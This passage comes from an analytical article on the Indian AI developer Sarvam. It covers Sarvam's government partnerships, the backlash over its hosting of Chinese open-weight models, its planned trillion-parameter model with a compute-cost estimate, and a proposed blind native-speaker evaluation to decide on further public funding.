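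Several governments have also partnered with Sarvam. The authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, plans to use Sarvam's technology for voice services and fraud alerts in ten languages. The technology will run on the authority's own computers, which is a good reason to choose a model whose developer is nearby and can adapt it. Odisha is working with Sarvam on a 50-megawatt data centre, and Tamil Nadu on a 20-megawatt one. These partnerships show that officials want an Indian supplier, but they aren't yet evidence that citizens get better service from one.

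### The dispute over Chinese models

On 17 November, Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, warned that reliance on foreign AI could make India a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The same week, Sarvam began selling access to open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Its new service, Token Factory, offers them alongside Sarvam's own models and runs them all on computers in India.

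Many people online accused Sarvam of abandoning its mission, since it had built its main model with public support. Kumar replied that building models is expensive and that selling tokens helps pay for it. The founders said that private investors had paid for all the chips behind Token Factory. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reports that Raghavan also argued that customers who use models on foreign servers give up their data as well as their money.

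According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), by 25 November the government had denied any misuse of the mission's support, saying that the aid was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate.

That answers the accusation about money, as long as the chips really are separate. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think critics are right to hold Sarvam to account for the technology it was supposed to develop, but they mostly blame government policy. They think the mission should have helped hundreds of companies try different things, including chips, datasets and security products, instead of picking a few champions.

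Keeping data in India limits what foreign companies and governments can see, but it doesn't stop criminals from stealing it. Criminal marketplaces now sell prompts and answers stolen from companies that host AI models, for about $1,000 a terabyte, and some contain passwords and details of banks' networks. India has no mature security standard for these hosts, so customers have to rely on Sarvam's own account of its precautions.

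During the dispute, Sarvam also gave the most useful figure so far on demand, saying it was already handling more than 450 billion tokens a day on a single Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That is about 300 tokens a day for every person in India, although a few companies running AI agents, some possibly abroad, could account for much of it. Sarvam does not appear to have given a comparable figure for its own models.

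Customers evidently want cheap, capable models, and some want them hosted in India. Fewer seem to care who trained them. This weakens the commercial case for publicly funding the training of general-purpose models, but it may not apply to speech recognition or smaller languages, which DeepSeek had less reason to work on. Thousands of GPUs in the mission's pool are idle, but Sarvam's private chips are busy, which suggests that Indian developers do have a use for GPUs.

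### The trillion-parameter plan

At its first Epoch conference, which opened on 30 July 2026, Sarvam said it would develop a much larger model, with at least a trillion parameters, according to the Chinese site Sina Tech (新浪科技, 2026). Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company plans to train it from scratch in India and charge a fifth of what global rivals do.

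At the end of August, the target was to release Sarvam's new model within six months, by about the end of February 2027, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, which has invested in Sarvam, said the model would be very competitive globally. Sarvam had not released it by early December, and the November update was to the existing 105B model.

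With a trillion parameters, the new model would be nearly ten times the size of Sarvam's largest so far, the 105B, but only about a third the size of the Chinese model Kimi K3. If, like the 105B, it used a tenth of its parameters for each token and trained on 12 trillion tokens, it would need about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 4,096 H100s could do that in 51 days, for about ₹77 crore ($8.2 million) at the mission's list price.

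The whole project would cost far more, judging by Sarvam's first grant, of which the main training runs should have needed only a small part. But the company was raising $300 million in the round that valued it at $1.5 billion, so it could probably pay for much of the work itself. It is unclear whether the mission is contributing. Before funding the model, the government should ask whether Sarvam would build it without public money.

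### A test for further support

The mission could test fairly cheaply whether its models deserve more funding. Native speakers of each of the 22 scheduled languages would write new questions about pensions, crops, school lessons and small businesses, and keep them secret until the test. Other native speakers would mark the answers without knowing which model gave them. About 1,000 questions per language would be enough to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

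The most important choice in evaluating Sarvam's model is which model to compare it with. Without Sarvam's model, a ministry would probably take a good foreign open-weight model, train it further on Indian data and run it in India. Sarvam used that approach itself for an earlier model, Sarvam M, which it built on a model from the French company Mistral. The fair comparison is therefore with an adapted version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Google's Gemma 4, at the same cost per answer. Speech models need a separate test on real phone calls, with background noise and regional accents.

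Suppose each question costs ₹200 to write, and three people mark the answers from both models at ₹50 each. The whole text test would cost about ₹1.1 crore ($118,000), less than half a per cent of the support for Sarvam. If the Indian models do better, the government should fund their next versions, at least in the languages where they are ahead. If the adapted foreign models do equally well, the government would get more from paying for Indian-language data, which would improve any model that used it.
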